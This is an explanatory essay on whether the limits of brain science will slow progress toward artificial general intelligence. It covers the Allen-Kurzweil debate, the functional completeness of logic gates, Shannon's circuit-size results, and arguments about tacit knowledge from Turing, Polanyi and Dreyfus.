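# Whether the limits of neuroscience will slow AI, and why human intelligence is hard to define formally

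## The argument that AI must wait for brain science

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do, though researchers have not agreed on a single definition. Some people doubt that AGI will come soon because the human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, and scientists do not yet know how it works. They argue that engineers cannot build what they cannot exactly describe, so AGI will have to wait until brain science catches up.

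This reasoning relies on the engineering distinction between a specification and an implementation. A specification describes what a system must do, exactly enough for someone to build a machine from it or check a machine against it. An implementation is one particular way of doing it. Sorting a list of numbers can be specified in one sentence: the output must contain the same numbers as the input, and no number may come before a smaller one. Programmers have written dozens of implementations, which differ greatly in speed and in the steps they take, and that sentence is enough to check the output of any of them. It is much harder to write such a sentence for holding a conversation, or for intelligence in general.

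A neuron is a nerve cell that takes in signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse when those signals add up to enough. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron affects the next, usually by releasing a chemical, and its strength can change with use. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections between them. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming in by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. These units only loosely resemble neurons, and most artificial networks are not models of any actual brain.

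### The argument in five steps

People usually state the argument in a sentence or two and leave some of its steps unspoken. The version here is a reconstruction, not a quotation. It mentions logic gates, which engineers use to build digital computers. A logic gate takes one or more true/false inputs and gives a true/false output determined by those inputs.

1. Anyone who wants to build a machine with some ability needs an exact specification of that ability.
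2. Computing components such as logic gates do not supply one.
3. For human intelligence, the specification can come only from a scientific understanding of the brain.
4. That understanding grows slowly.
5. So progress toward AGI will be slow.

The first four lines are premises and the last is the conclusion. Premise 2 is meant to rule out the possibility that faster chips will be enough by themselves. The key word in premise 1 is "exact", because a builder who can work from a rough description or a set of examples has less to wait for. The key word in premise 3 is "only". If a specification could come from psychology, mathematics, or observing what people do without studying how their brains do it, then slow progress in neuroscience need not hold AI up.

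The conclusion also depends on an assumption not stated in the five lines, that a great deal of the necessary understanding is still missing. Otherwise, slow growth in understanding would not mean a long delay.

### Allen and Greaves on the "complexity brake"

The best-known related argument appears in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an essay that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. The essay responds to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made famous his prediction that the "singularity" would arrive in about 2045. The singularity is a supposed point at which machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows.

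Kurzweil got his date by extrapolation. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he held that technology advances at least exponentially and always has. According to a passage in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), he therefore expected the 21st century to bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the time when he wrote.

Allen and Greaves allowed that a singularity might come one day, but they disputed the timetable. They argued that running existing programs on faster hardware would not produce a superhuman mind, and that somebody would have to write far more capable software. They wrote, as quoted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), that this requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", and that scientists were "just scraping the surface" of it. Together, these claims are close to premises 1 to 3.

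Allen and Greaves gave a reason for premise 4, which they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories. Closer study of the brain had revealed more and more variation between neural structures, and Allen and Greaves wrote that "the more we learn, the more we realize there is to know". As an invented example, suppose neuroscientists double what they know every ten years, but each doubling also reveals that the whole job is twice as big as they had thought. Their knowledge grows exponentially, but the fraction of the job they have completed stays the same. Allen and Greaves expected the complexity brake to last for the foreseeable future, but not for ever, because the brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys physical laws.

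They added that big conceptual advances come at irregular intervals, and that a new theory sometimes forces researchers to reopen questions they had thought closed. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasting, lists the essay's examples: long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a synapse after repeated activity), the arrangement of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) in columns, and neuroplasticity (the brain's capacity to rewire itself).

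### Three routes to the software

AI Impacts also describes the essay as considering three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or create an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

The complexity brake is their answer to anyone who hopes to understand the brain in time. Against duplication they used a comparison with birds, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes. Someone who wants to simulate a bird's flight in different conditions will not get there with "a complete diagram of bird anatomy", because the simulation also depends on how the parts work together. In the same way a perfect scan of a brain's wiring would leave out how each piece behaves, and Allen and Greaves held that scientists knew little about that. (Whether a copyist could do without such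 knowledge is the subject of "Copying a brain without understanding it".)

A programmer who instead created an equivalent from scratch would not have to study the brain at all. By listing this route, Allen and Greaves made a weaker claim than premise 3, under which brain science is the only possible source. Slow neuroscience alone therefore does not establish their conclusion, so they also needed to argue that AI research itself was moving slowly, and they did. A later Big Think survey of the dispute quotes their essay's description of AI's advances as "narrow, rigid, and brittle". According to AI Impacts, they also argued that AI research seemed far from producing an equivalent to the brain, that it showed no sign of exponential improvement, and that the complexity brake would slow it too. These are claims about computer science as it stood in 2011, so no discovery about neurons could settle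 them.

Another sentence in the essay, excerpted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, seems to conflict with this: "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software" that might set off a singularity. Read strictly, that rules out building such software from scratch unless the builders understand thinking first. The two passages are consistent if "cognition" means thinking in general, which AI researchers might come to understand through their own experiments as well as through neuroscience. On that reading, Allen and Greaves wanted a theory of intelligence and cared little which science it came from. But they also wrote that Kurzweil's timetable would "absolutely require" a massive acceleration in understanding "every facet of the human brain", which matches premise 3 almost word for word.

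AI Impacts was not persuaded that the essay settled anything. People with at least as much expertise disagreed about the rates of progress, and Allen and Greaves described those rates without giving measurements. Knowing that a field moves slowly and has far to go is not enough to tell whether it will reach its goal by a given year.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in the same magazine. In *Kurzweil responds*, he complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he was parodying, since Allen cited only an essay from 2001. The longer extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* contain the substance of Kurzweil's reply.

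Allen and Greaves objected that Kurzweil's law was not a physical law, and that such laws work "until they don't". Kurzweil answered the first objection with a comparison from thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, yet the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. He thought technology was similar, with single projects succeeding or failing unpredictably while overall price and performance follow a smooth curve. He answered the second by arguing that a trend can outlast a particular technology. Engineers in the 1950s could shrink vacuum tubes only so far, but as that limit came into view, the pressure to find a successor grew, and computing went on improving. Both answers are about measurable things like the cost of a calculation, but Allen and Greaves were mainly worried about understanding, for which nobody had a comparable curve. The biologist PZ Myers had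 already raised this problem in an earlier round of the dispute. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, made the same complaint about Kurzweil that AI Impacts made about Allen, which was that he gave no baseline for how much scientists knew about the brain and no way to tell how fast they were learning the rest.

Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain neuron by neuron without knowing what the parts were for. He planned to study how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, and then borrow the brain's methods. In an earlier exchange, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he had suggested replacing whole clusters of neurons with algorithms that do the same job, often with much less computation. On this view, brain science would speed AI up, but AI was already progressing without it. He remarked in the 2011 reply that much of the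 field had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". Though made in passing, this remark is the part of his reply that bears most directly on premise 3.

### How much design fits in a genome

The most disputed part of the reply is an argument about information, directed against premise 4. If every circuit in the brain were unique, as Kurzweil took Allen to be saying, the design would need hundreds of trillions of bytes. The genome, which carries the design, is far smaller. So the design must be much simpler than the finished brain looks, and neuroscientists have less to work out than the complexity brake implies.

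Human DNA has about three billion letters. Each is one of four kinds and so takes two bits, which makes six billion bits in total, or roughly 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetition, so it can be compressed. Kurzweil put the compressed size at about 50 million bytes in a passage quoted in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), and at 30 to 100 million in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. Listing the brain's connections would take far more space. It takes 37 bits to identify one neuron among 86 billion, so a list of only the neuron at the far end of each of the brain's 100 trillion connections would fill about 460 trillion bytes, some nine million times the 50-million-byte estimate for the genome.

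A genome therefore cannot list all the brain's connections. Kurzweil's explanation was redundancy, meaning that the genome describes a few patterns and the growing brain repeats them. He counted about a billion pattern-recognising units in the cortex. In the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps with skilled movement, he counted about ten billion repeats of a module made of four neuron types. He granted that experience adds a great deal of information after birth, but said this was no special obstacle for AI systems because they can learn from experience too.

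Myers thought the inference was bad. A small amount of information can start a process whose later steps and interactions keep adding more, so the initial amount doesn't limit the complexity of the result. The number of transistors in an Intel processor, for example, doesn't show that the operating systems and games that run on it are simple. In his first post on the subject, published by Gizmodo as *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, Myers described the genome as a collection of molecular tools wrapped in conditional logic. The brain takes shape as cells respond to one another during development, and biologists understood only a tiny fraction of those interactions. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger later developed the idea in a book, *The Self-Assembling Brain* (Princeton University Press). According to TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain*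 (2021), Hiesinger regards the genome as an algorithm that develops a brain given time and energy, not as a blueprint that depicts one, so the only way to get the result is to let the process run.

Kurzweil and Myers were partly talking about two different quantities, the length of the shortest recipe for a thing and the work it takes to understand the thing once it exists. A short recipe can produce something that is hard to understand. For example, a procedure called Rule 30, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram studied, colours each square in a row black or white according to the three squares above it. The rule fits in eight bits, yet the column down the middle of the resulting pattern is so irregular that Wolfram's software Mathematica used it as a source of random numbers. Kurzweil has a good case that the recipe for a brain is short, at least for a brain before experience has shaped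 it, though DNA needs a living cell to act on it much as a program needs a computer. But a short recipe would not make the brain easy to understand. Kurzweil also did not propose to work the brain out from the genome, and Skepticblog noted that he and Myers agreed this could not be done.

The rest of his argument depended on redundancy. If a billion cortical modules are alike, a scientist who understands one of them understands most of the cortex. Myers agreed that the cortex is repetitive but denied that this helps so much. Pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex, share a recognisable shape, but he called each one "as unique as a snowflake" and said the differences matter to how the brain works. Experiments would have to show whether these differences matter for intelligence in general or only make one person's brain different from another's.

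### Where the premises come under test

The sections below do not take the premises in numerical order. What logic gates can build tests premise 2. The abilities that people have but cannot write down as rules bear on premise 1, as do the arguments that nobody can formalise human intelligence at all. If those arguments succeed, the obstacle is closer to an impossibility than a delay. Definitions of intelligence, first by tests and then by mathematics, challenge premise 3, because a good definition that did not mention neurons would be a specification from another source. Machine learning from examples is the hardest test of premise 1, and it also bears on Allen and Greaves's extra claim that AI research was slow. Premise 4 depends on how much of the brain scientists now understand. Brain copying then tests whether a builder needs to understand the brain at all. The history of what AI has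 taken from neuroscience, and the things that brains still do better than machines, bear on premise 3 again. The last section covers the conclusion that progress toward AGI will be slow.

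## What logic gates can build and what they leave unspecified

Premise 2 of the waiting argument is that logic gates do not exactly specify human abilities. People sometimes shorten this to the claim that gates, or NAND gates in particular, are not enough for intelligence. The shorter claim has several possible meanings, at least one of which is false.

### Every truth table from one kind of gate

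A truth table lists the output of a gate or circuit for every combination of inputs. Here are the tables for four common gates with inputs A and B, where 1 means true and 0 means false.

| A | B | A NAND B | A AND B | A OR B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A NAND ("not and") gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. XOR is short for "exclusive or", and an XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. An engineer who has only NAND gates can still make the others, along with NOT, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1:

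- NOT A is A NAND A, a single gate with A wired to both inputs.
- A AND B is a NAND gate followed by a NOT, which makes two gates.
- A OR B is (NOT A) NAND (NOT B), which makes three gates. The output is 0 only when NOT A and NOT B are both 1, and that happens only when A and B are both 0.
- A XOR B takes four gates. If M stands for A NAND B, then A XOR B is (A NAND M) NAND (B NAND M).

With NOT, AND and OR, the engineer can build a circuit for any truth table, however many inputs it has. Jukna (2012), in *Boolean Function Complexity*, gives the standard recipe. Pick out the rows of the table whose output is 1. For each of those rows, write an AND that is 1 on that row and on no other, and then join all the ANDs with ORs. Suppose three people vote, and the output should be 1 when at least two of them vote yes. Four rows have output 1, so the recipe gives:

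(A AND B AND NOT C) OR (A AND NOT B AND C) OR (NOT A AND B AND C) OR (A AND B AND C)

If the output column has no 1s, A AND (NOT A) gives that output. Since NAND gates can build NOT, AND and OR, they can reproduce every truth table with a finite number of inputs. Engineers call this property functional completeness. According to the encyclopedia article *Switching circuit*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce showed in 1880–81 that NAND alone is enough, as is NOR, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0.

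The recipe always gives a circuit, but often a much bigger one than necessary. The voting rule, for example, simplifies to (A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C). The excess is much larger for the parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Changing any single input changes the output, so every AND has to include every input and covers only one row. With 20 inputs, that takes 524,288 ANDs. A chain of 19 XOR gates, built from 76 NAND gates, computes the same function.

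### Memory, and why general computation needs a lot of it

The output of these circuits depends only on their present inputs. To give a circuit memory, an engineer feeds an output back in as an input. Two NAND gates can do this if the output of each is wired to an input of the other. Each gate's remaining input is a control wire that normally carries a 1. If the first gate outputs 1, the second gate receives two 1s and outputs 0, and that 0 keeps the first gate at 1. The opposite arrangement, with the first gate at 0 and the second at 1, is just as stable, so the pair can store one bit. Briefly setting the first gate's control wire to 0 forces that gate to output 1, and it stays at 1 after the wire returns to 1. Doing the same to the second gate's control wire sets the second gate to 1 and the first to 0.

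A circuit with k such bits of memory can hold at most 2^k different states, which is too few even for some simple tasks. For example, a machine that checks whether a row of opening brackets is followed by an equally long row of closing brackets has to store the number of opening brackets it has read. With 10 bits it can distinguish only 1,024 counts. Adding bits raises that limit, but any fixed number of bits is too few for a long enough row.

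In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer without this limit. A Turing machine has a control unit with a finite number of states, and a tape that never runs out. At each step it reads the symbol on one square of the tape. A fixed table determines, from that symbol and the current state, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. An engineer could build the control unit from gates, since the table is finite, but no fixed number of gates could replace the tape. Turing also proved that there are universal machines, which can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it on the tape.

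Being able to act as a NAND gate does not directly make a system universal, as Wolfram points out in *A New Kind of Science*. The system also needs some way to store arbitrarily large amounts of data and to apply the right combinations of NAND operations to it. Real computers have finite memories, so strictly speaking they are very large finite circuits. A Turing machine's endless tape matters for the theory because it lets one program handle inputs of every length. A circuit without memory is enough for a job with a fixed number of inputs.

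### Neurons as logical parts

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, showed that a simplified nerve cell could do the work of a gate. Warren McCulloch was a psychiatrist and neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts was a young logician. Their idealised neuron either fires or stays silent at each tick of a clock. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fired on the previous tick and none of its inhibitory inputs did. The connections never change. (Whether real neurons are much like this is a matter for "How much of the brain is understood".)

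Such a neuron with two excitatory inputs is an AND gate if both must be active for it to fire, and an OR gate if one is enough. With one excitatory input A and one inhibitory input B, it computes "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of these neurons can compute any true/false function of which inputs fired at given moments in the past, provided the function is false when all the inputs are silent, because a neuron needs something to excite it. A NAND gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 0, so a network that imitates one needs an extra neuron that fires on every tick.

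Their worked example was a sensory illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a feeling of heat, but if it stays there longer, it feels cold. They first wrote this as rules relating four neurons: a heat receptor, a cold receptor, and two others whose firing stands for the sensations of heat and cold. The heat-sensation neuron should fire if the heat receptor fired one tick ago, or if the cold receptor fired three ticks ago but not two ticks ago. The cold-sensation neuron should fire if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two ticks. They then broke each rule into its smallest logical pieces, drew a network for each piece, and connected the networks.

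The procedure is mechanical once somebody has written the rule. The rule for the skin illusion takes two lines, but nobody has written one for holding a conversation.

McCulloch and Pitts also dealt with memory. A signal can travel round a loop of neurons indefinitely, so a network with loops can respond to events from any time in its past. If such a network also has a tape it can read and write on, it can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. Without the tape, it can compute only some of them.

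Another of their results matters for premise 3. Any logical function can be realised by an unlimited number of different networks, so nobody can work out from a person's behaviour alone which network produced it. They regarded this as bad news for psychiatrists, who need to know which network a patient has. It is better news for engineers, because a machine can reproduce the behaviour without copying the wiring.

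### From building to describing

Five years later, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena in September 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann addressed the claim that the human nervous system does things too complicated for any ordinary mechanism. People had often made this claim, and some had tried to name examples. He thought the theorems of McCulloch and Pitts refuted it, because if someone can put a behaviour "completely and unambiguously into words", some finite network can produce it.

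That is a little too strong in general, because mathematicians can define exactly some tasks that no machine can carry out (see "Arguments that human intelligence cannot be formalised at all"), but it is right about any behaviour that comes down to a finite truth table. Once a sceptic has exactly described a behaviour of this kind, they can no longer say that no machine could have it. They can still say that the network would be impractically large or that nobody can give the description, which were the two problems that von Neumann said remained.

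He thought that people could always describe any single piece of behaviour, though perhaps at great length, but he worried about describing the whole. It is easy to say how an organism might recognise triangles with three straight sides. But people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps in their outlines, or are only patches of shading. He suspected that a complete list would be very long and have unclear boundaries. Triangles are only a small part of the ability to see that two shapes are alike, which is a tiny part of the general concept of analogy. He saw no basis for saying whether a full account of visual analogy would take thousands of volumes, millions, or some impractical number.

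He then suggested that "the connection pattern of the visual brain itself" might be the simplest possible definition of visual analogy. A description is usually shorter than the thing it describes, but for something extremely complicated, any description in words might be longer than the thing itself.

This suggestion supports premise 3 more than anything else in the lecture does. If no description of human vision is shorter than the wiring of the visual brain, anyone who wants a specification has a good reason to study brains. But von Neumann offered this only as a possibility, with a brief remark that some results in modern logic supported it. Even if he was right, the specification would be a wiring diagram, which someone might copy without a scientific theory of how it works. The diagram also wouldn't have to be of a brain. Many different networks can behave in the same way, so a different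 network that detected the same likenesses would be an equally good definition, and it might be just as short.

In the discussion afterwards, the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether the need to put a problem into words first was itself a difficulty. Von Neumann replied that people might well be able to describe everything the nervous system outwardly does in 10 or 20 years. The method of McCulloch and Pitts would then turn the description into a network. But he suspected that this network would be much larger than a brain, and possibly too large for the physical universe. He said the real task was to find a network of plausible size, which meant learning the principles by which the brain is organised. McCulloch said he envied von Neumann for working with machines that came with a blueprint of what they were supposed to do, whereas a psychiatrist had to deal with something more like an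 enemy's machine.

Von Neumann also made a forecast that resembles the waiting argument. The largest computers of 1948 had about 20,000 switching elements, and he doubted that engineers could build far more complex ones without "a very advanced and subtle theory of automata and information". He meant a mathematical theory, not neuroscience, of how many steps a computation takes and how a machine can keep working when its parts fail. Engineers now put tens of billions of transistors on a single chip, and they got there without waiting for a complete theory of that kind.

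### A handwritten 3 as a truth table

Reading handwriting is a simple task by the standards of human intelligence. Suppose a machine has to decide whether a black-and-white image, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, shows a handwritten 3. Each of the 784 pixels is either black or white, so the machine has 784 true/false inputs, and its answer is a single true/false output. Because NAND gates are functionally complete, some circuit of them gives the correct answer for every image.

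The standard method for finding that circuit starts from the truth table, which has 2^784 rows, or about 10^236. The observable universe contains an estimated 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write the table down, let alone fill in the answers. Nearly all the rows are easy, because their images look like static and the answer is no. But scattered among them are an enormous number of images that do show a 3, including wide, narrow and slanted 3s, 3s with flat tops, and 3s with a gap where the pen skipped. A rule such as "two curves, one above the other, both open to the left" needs a definition of a curve, then exceptions, and soon has the same trouble as the list of triangles.

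There is also no single correct table, because some scrawls could be a 3 or a 5 and people disagree about them. If people disagreed about only 1,000 images, 2^1,000 tables would have an equal claim to be right. This helps a builder, because any of those tables would do. It also counts a little against premise 1. The ability people call "recognising a 3" has no exact specification, even in principle, until someone makes arbitrary decisions about the doubtful cases, and a machine can be useful whichever way those decisions go.

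### How many gates it might take

Functional completeness also sets no limit on the size of the circuit. In *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949), the mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon showed that most functions need very large circuits. He proved this by counting. Each circuit computes one function, and there are far more functions than small circuits, so most functions have no small circuit.

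A truth table with n inputs has 2^n rows, and each row can have output 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) different functions of n inputs. That makes 16 functions of two inputs, 256 of three and about 4 billion of five. In a circuit of s two-input NAND gates, numbered so that the last one gives the circuit's output, each gate input can come from any of the n original inputs or any of the s gates. There are therefore (s+n)^2 ways to connect one gate and (s+n)^(2s) ways to connect them all. This total includes duplicates and circuits that make no sense, but an upper limit is enough for the argument.

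There are about 10^(3×10^235) functions of 784 inputs, but at most about 10^(4.6×10^234) circuits with 10^232 gates. The second exponent is less than a sixth of the first, and each circuit computes only one function, so nearly all of the functions need more than 10^232 gates.

Shannon worked on telephone equipment, so he counted the contacts on relays (electrically operated switches) rather than gates. He found that nearly all functions of n inputs need about 2^n/n contacts. He wrote that people had previously guessed from the smallest cases that the number might grow no faster than n squared. Beame (2008), in *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity*, proves the corresponding result for two-input gates and states a theorem by Oleg Lupanov that no function needs much more than 2^n/n. For 784 inputs, this is about 10^233 gates. Umans, in *Circuit Lower Bounds*, states that a function drawn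 at random will almost certainly need a circuit of roughly this size.

A handwritten 3 with one pixel changed is almost always still a 3. With a random function, whose table is filled in by tossing a coin for every row, changing one pixel would be as likely as not to change the answer. Reading a 3 would be hopeless if it were like computing a random function.

Shannon noticed the same difference in his own work. His theorem implied that typical functions needed enormous numbers of contacts, yet almost every relay he met in practice had fewer than 20. He compared this with transcendental numbers, such as pi, which are not solutions of any ordinary polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Almost all numbers are transcendental, but a number picked at random from a mathematics book probably is not. He said practical functions are simple because designers can often choose easy ones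 and because most useful jobs break up into smaller jobs. If a function of 784 inputs depends only on one yes/no answer from each half of the image, it needs at most about 5×10^115 gates instead of 10^233, and breaking the halves up further saves much more.

Programs that read handwritten digits have existed for decades, which is better evidence that reading a 3 is one of the easy functions. Beame describes a theorem by Michael Fischer and Nicholas Pippenger which implies that any such program can be converted into a circuit. If a Turing machine finishes in T steps, a circuit can do the same work with a number of gates proportional to T times the logarithm of T. For a digit reader that took ten million steps, that product would be about 230 million. The multiplying constant would raise the number of gates, but not to anywhere near 10^232.

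So small circuits for the job exist, but finding one by trying circuits at random would be impossible. Even with only 1,000 gates, the formula above gives about 10^6,500 ways to connect them to 784 pixels. Many of those are duplicates, but removing them would still leave far more than a computer could search.

Shannon's abstract distinguishes analysis (working out what a given circuit does) from synthesis (finding a circuit that meets given conditions). He called analysis comparatively simple and synthesis generally harder. In both cases the engineer starts with something definite. A telephone company can say which switches should close when somebody dials a 3, but it is much harder to say which patterns of pixels count as a written 3.

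### What "NAND gates are insufficient" can mean

The recipe with ANDs and ORs proves that any finite true/false function can be computed by some arrangement of NAND gates. Some people who say that NAND gates are insufficient for intelligence mean that no arrangement could produce the right outputs, and for these functions they are wrong. The arrangement might be too big to build, but showing that requires evidence about the particular function. Shannon's theorem alone does not provide that evidence, because it describes typical functions, and the functions people care about are very unlike those.

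Others mean that the human mind does something no step-by-step procedure can do, whatever it runs on. This claim is about minds, not NAND gates, and "Arguments that human intelligence cannot be formalised at all" covers it.

The remaining meaning is premise 2, that someone who knows gates can compute every function still does not know which function to build. This is true because gates are complete. They can be built into any of the 2^(2^784) functions of an image, so knowing what they can compute does not help anyone find the function that picks out the 3s. The same is true of relays and of the idealised neurons of McCulloch and Pitts.

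Premise 2 is therefore sound, but it gives the waiting argument only limited support. It means that the choice of function has to come from something other than the gates, but does not establish whether it has to come from brain science. Faster chips also remain relevant. They can't pick out a function through speed alone, but they can speed up the search for one if the builder has some way to tell a good candidate from a bad one. "Learning from examples instead of writing a specification" describes how a large collection of labelled images can provide a way to do this.

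## Abilities people have but cannot write down as rules

The founders of AI planned to write programs by describing human abilities exactly. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) outlined a two-month study by ten people, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can ...". The founders thought the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory for many of the brain's higher functions, but they saw a bigger obstacle in "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

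The conjecture resembles premise 1 because in both, the description comes before the machine. It doesn't resemble premise 3, because the proposal listed networks of model neurons as one of seven topics, along with language, abstraction and creativity, and nothing in it makes work on the others depend on brain science.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two more of AI's founders, had a definite idea of what the descriptions should look like. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), they defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds patterns called symbols, joins them into expressions, and can create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for something in the world or for a process the machine can carry out. For example, a program might hold the expression "the cup is on the tray" and a rule that whatever is on a tray moves with it. When someone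 moves the tray, the program can infer where the cup is.

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough system of this kind can be organised to be intelligent. They called this an empirical hypothesis and said it could be false.

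Even if a physical symbol system has sufficient means for general intelligence, as Newell and Simon hypothesised, somebody still has to find the right way to organise it, just as somebody with a box of NAND gates has to work out how to connect them. Newell and Simon remarked that a universal computer can carry out any computation "provided that it is specified".

### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

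Five years before the Dartmouth proposal, Turing (1950) considered an objection to this kind of project, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. It starts from the claim that nobody can write rules that tell a person what to do in every situation. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could turn both on together. Stopping may be safest, but it could cause some new difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write a complete set of rules.

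Turing rejected an argument that he reconstructed as follows: people who lived by a definite set of rules would be no better than machines, but there is no such set, so people cannot be machines. The conclusion does not follow. The same reasoning would show that dogs are not animals, because cats are animals and dogs are not cats.

Turing suspected that the argument seemed better than it was because people confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are instructions that a person can know and act on, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People obey these laws whether or not anyone has discovered them. Turing granted that if there were no complete laws of behaviour, people would not be machines. But the only way to look for such laws is scientific observation, and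 a failed search, however long, would not justify concluding that there are none.

He supported this with a challenge. He had put a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any 16-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number, and he doubted that a thousand years would be long enough. An observer who entered a number every two seconds for a thousand years would try about 16 billion, or roughly one in 630,000 of the possible inputs. If each unit of storage held one bit, there would be about 10^301 possible programs of that size. A few dozen replies might well contain enough information to identify the right one, but nobody could search through so many candidates.

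The challenge is now known as Turing's wager. In *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017) took it as an argument that a complete mathematical description of the mind would take well over a thousand years. They acknowledged that neuroscientists can measure what happens inside a brain, which Turing's observer could not do with the computer, and that supercomputers can test thousands of candidate equations a second. They still thought there were far too many candidates. They may be right, but Turing's passage contains no estimate for the brain. They ended by quoting his remark that nobody could ever say "We have searched enough", but left out the words that follow, "There are no such laws", which are the claim he was attacking.

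The wager is also a harder task than building an intelligent machine, because Turing's observer has to predict the exact replies of one program, while a builder doesn't have to predict what any particular person will say. Turing made a similar point about the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print when asked for pi, but it could pick at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. A questioner who saw only the typed answers would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

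### Polanyi on knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, built a theory of knowledge around skills that people cannot explain. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he pointed out that a person can pick out a known face among a million others but usually cannot say how. Such know-how is called tacit knowledge.

Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip to one side steers into a curve towards that side. Polanyi gave the rule that the radius of the curve should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt. At 5 metres per second and a tilt of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres, and at 10 degrees it is about half that. Cyclists do not calculate this, and most have never heard of the rule. Memorising it would not help a beginner stay upright.

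He also cited an experiment by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The people soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, yet they could not identify the syllables when questioned. Another psychologist, Charles Eriksen, disputed the result in 1956 but accepted it in 1960.

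Polanyi went further and held that even written knowledge depends on tacit knowledge. Someone who has memorised a driving manual without ever seeing a car still has to learn which objects the words refer to and get the feel of the controls. More instructions would not solve this, because the reader would have to know how to apply those too. Computers do not have this difficulty, since their circuits carry out each instruction mechanically, but their programmers have to supply everything a human reader would have filled in.

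He rejected the idea that a computer could reproduce mental processes, because he thought people recognise those processes largely from details they cannot list. He added that he would refuse to credit a machine with thought and feeling "however perfectly it would reproduce the outward actions". That is a claim about what it takes to have a mind, and it is compatible with a machine doing everything a person does.

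### Dreyfus on background understanding

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used similar observations against the AI programs of his time. His RAND Corporation paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) compared the field's promises with its results. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 the chess program he had written with Newell and Cliff Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

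Dreyfus thought better programs would not solve the problem. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, its past performance and its jockey. Occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. Nobody can list all such facts in advance. A program that checked every possibly relevant fact would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes miss what an intelligent person would notice. People keep these possibilities at the edge of awareness without going through them one by one, and Dreyfus held that a digital computer could not do this.

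He made a related argument about words whose meanings depend on one another. A chess programmer has to define "danger", but whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced checkmate is coming. The programmer cannot define some of these conditions without referring to danger again. A human player makes the idea only as precise as the current move needs.

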